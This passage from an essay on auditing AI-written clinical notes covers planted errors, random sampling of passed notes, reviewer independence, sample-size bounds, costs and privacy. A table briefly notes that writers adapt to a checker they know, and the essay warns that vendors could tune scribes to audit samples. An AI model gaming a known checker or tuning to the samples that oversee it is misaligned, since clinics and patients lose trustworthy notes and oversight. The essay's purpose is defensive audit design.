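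Another advantage is that a clinic can cheaply plant errors in hundreds of notes, but checkers may find these errors unusually easy to spot. On 42 hardware designs for which Mahmud had both real and planted bugs, the 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and only 9 of 504 planted ones. Planted errors can also be hard to spot. *Tampered ML* (2026) reports that leading models missed many single flaws planted in research proposals, even with the sound version alongside. They tended to reward specific, conventional text even when it contained the flaw. The paper's discussion calls these results optimistic because real proposals have several weaknesses at once and no sound version for comparison.

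The hospital auditors of the 1980s hid the original codes from the second coder, and a Google DeepMind study supports hiding a model's verdict from human reviewers in the same way. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports how accurately people and a model that searched the web checked 1,918 AI-written sentences. The model was right 87.7 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3 percent when people took over the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident, and to 91.3 percent when they could also see the evidence it had found. Showing people the model's reasoning and verdict made them more likely to repeat its mistakes. Once they had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the full display, which included the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

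Having people review only the sentences the model was uncertain about missed more than half of its errors. The model made about 236 errors in total. It was right on 60.5 percent of the 280 uncertain sentences, so about 111 of its errors were among them. The other 125 or so were in sentences it was confident about, which no person reviewed.

| Lesson from billing audits | Evidence that it applies to models |
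|---|---|
| Writers adapt to a checker they know | Kenton and colleagues observed this in mathematics |
| A reviewer should not see the first verdict | Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on a model's reasoning and verdict |
| More readers of the same record add little | Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found this outside medicine |
| Someone should sample what the checker passed | Inference, supported by the confident errors in Jain and colleagues' figures |
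| Auditors should track which way errors lean | Inference, since no study has applied the test to AI-written bills |
| Those who gain from a pass should not choose or pay the checker | Inference from an experiment with human pollution auditors |

### An audit for AI-written notes

Nobody has tested the following design as a whole. It combines the lessons above with what models and recordings make possible.

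The clinic's software picks a small share of visits at random and keeps their recordings, without telling the clinician, the scribe or the vendor which ones. A custodian outside the billing department holds each recording with the scribe's draft, the signed note and the codes. Keeping the draft lets auditors see whether the scribe or the clinician introduced an error. Without the draft, errors in opposite directions could cancel out, as they did in the 1988 hospital charts.

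People then review a random sample of the notes that the checker passed. Only this review will reveal cases where the checker wrongly agreed with the scribe. Each reviewer listens to the visit and lists the important facts and the appropriate visit level before opening the note. Making the list first helps them notice omissions. Reviewers need a written standard for what counts as an error, because Fox and colleagues' results varied so much with the instruction.

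The clinic also plants errors in copies of notes, which are kept out of patients' records. Some copies omit a fact, such as a drug allergy or that a specialist manages the patient's diabetes, and others add a false one, such as an examination that never happened. Some of the changes should raise the payment and others lower it. Artificial errors may be easier to catch, so the set should include real ones that reviewers found in earlier samples. Someone must also confirm that each planted error is an error. In Mahmud's first collection, six supposed bugs were only quirks of the testing software, and they made up half of the bugs the models seemed to miss.

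Reviewers record whether each error that affects payment raises or lowers the bill. With only seven errors, a split of six to one could easily be chance, but with 40, a split of 27 to 13 would be fairly strong evidence that errors tend to go one way. A clinic may therefore have to combine several rounds of review to collect enough errors. It should then compare the scribe's errors with those in notes that clinicians wrote themselves, because honest errors may not split evenly.

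Whoever runs the audit should earn a fixed fee and answer to neither the scribe's vendor nor the clinic's billing department. An insurer would be no more neutral than the clinic, but the two could choose an auditor together and split the cost. The auditor can tell the vendor what kinds of error it found, so that the vendor can improve the scribe, but the vendor should not see the notes in the current sample. The auditor should retire any sample the vendor has used for tuning.

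### How many notes to check

Suppose a share p of the passed notes contains an error. If reviewers draw n of them at random, the chance that they find no errors at all is

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of passed notes are flawed, the probability that a sample of 60 will contain no flawed notes is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. The clinic would therefore miss the problem about one time in 20.

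The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample. The 95 percent bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5 percent of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Passed notes reviewed, none flawed | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean sample if 1% are flawed | Chance of a clean sample if 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
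| 60 | 4.9% | 55% | 4.6% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 22% | 0.05% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% | Almost zero |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

If a clinic checks 300 passed notes and finds no flaws, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of its passed notes are flawed. In a clinic with 100,000 passed notes a year, that could still mean up to about 1,000 flawed notes.

The bound assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70 percent of flawed notes, finding no errors in a sample of 300 notes supports a bound of about 1.4 percent (1.0 ÷ 0.7), and if they catch a third, about 3 percent. Mixing notes with planted errors and notes known to be clean into the reviewers' pile would show how many errors they catch and reveal any reviewer who approves everything.

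Today's scribes are unlikely to produce a sample free of important omissions. At the rates in Fox and colleagues' omission benchmark and scribe census, about 12.4 percent of the notes that passed their fact-by-fact checker would still omit something important. A sample of 300 passing notes would then contain about 37 with important omissions, and the clinic could estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points.

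To estimate the checker's miss rate, reviewers need to examine the notes it flagged as well as a sample of those it passed. Suppose the checker flags 600 of 10,000 notes, and reviewers confirm errors in 360 of them. In a sample of 300 from the 9,400 it passed, they find 15 flawed notes, or 5 percent, which implies about 470 flawed notes among all those passed. The checker therefore missed roughly 470 of 830 flawed notes, or 57 percent, even though 95 percent of the notes it passed were fine.

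The sample must be random for any of this to hold. A clinic could also run a targeted search like RADV's if it keeps those results separate. Adding judges does not enlarge the sample, because nine models voting on 300 notes still provide evidence about only 300 notes. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as a separate observation, they found a significant difference in up to 28 percent of comparisons where a proper test found none.

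A good result for the whole clinic doesn't show that every doctor has a low error rate. If 300 notes come from 20 doctors, each contributes about 15, and finding no errors in 15 notes is compatible with an error rate of up to 18 percent.

### Costs and privacy objections

Most of an audit's cost is reviewers' time. Assuming a reviewer takes half an hour per note and costs $80 an hour, reviewing 300 notes costs $12,000. At 100,000 visits a year, that is 12 cents a visit, close to the 14 cents a note that Fox and colleagues' cheaper omission checker cost. For a practice with 5,000 visits a year, it is $2.40 a visit. Small practices that use the same scribe and checker could share an audit, although the combined result might hide a problem specific to one practice.

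Privacy is the more serious objection. A stored recording could leak or end up in a lawsuit, and knowing that someone may listen later could make patients less candid and doctors more guarded. Sampling limits the exposure, since 300 recordings are 0.3 percent of 100,000 visits. The clinic can limit it further by encrypting the files, letting only reviewers open them, and deleting each recording soon after its review and any appeal. Keeping only transcripts would be less intrusive, but reviewers couldn't catch speech-recognition errors.

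Patients should be able to refuse, but refusals can distort the sample. If people discussing addiction or mental illness refuse more often, the clinic will learn little from the audit about the notes where a mistake might do the most harm. The clinic should at least report the refusal rate for each type of visit.

A recording is also incomplete evidence, and reviewers will sometimes need test results too. A clinic that cannot keep patients' audio could send in actors with hidden recorders, as Weiner and colleagues did. If every note from their 105 visits had been accurate, the visits would have supported an upper bound of about 2.8 percent on the error rate, though only for the kinds of visit that an actor can fake.
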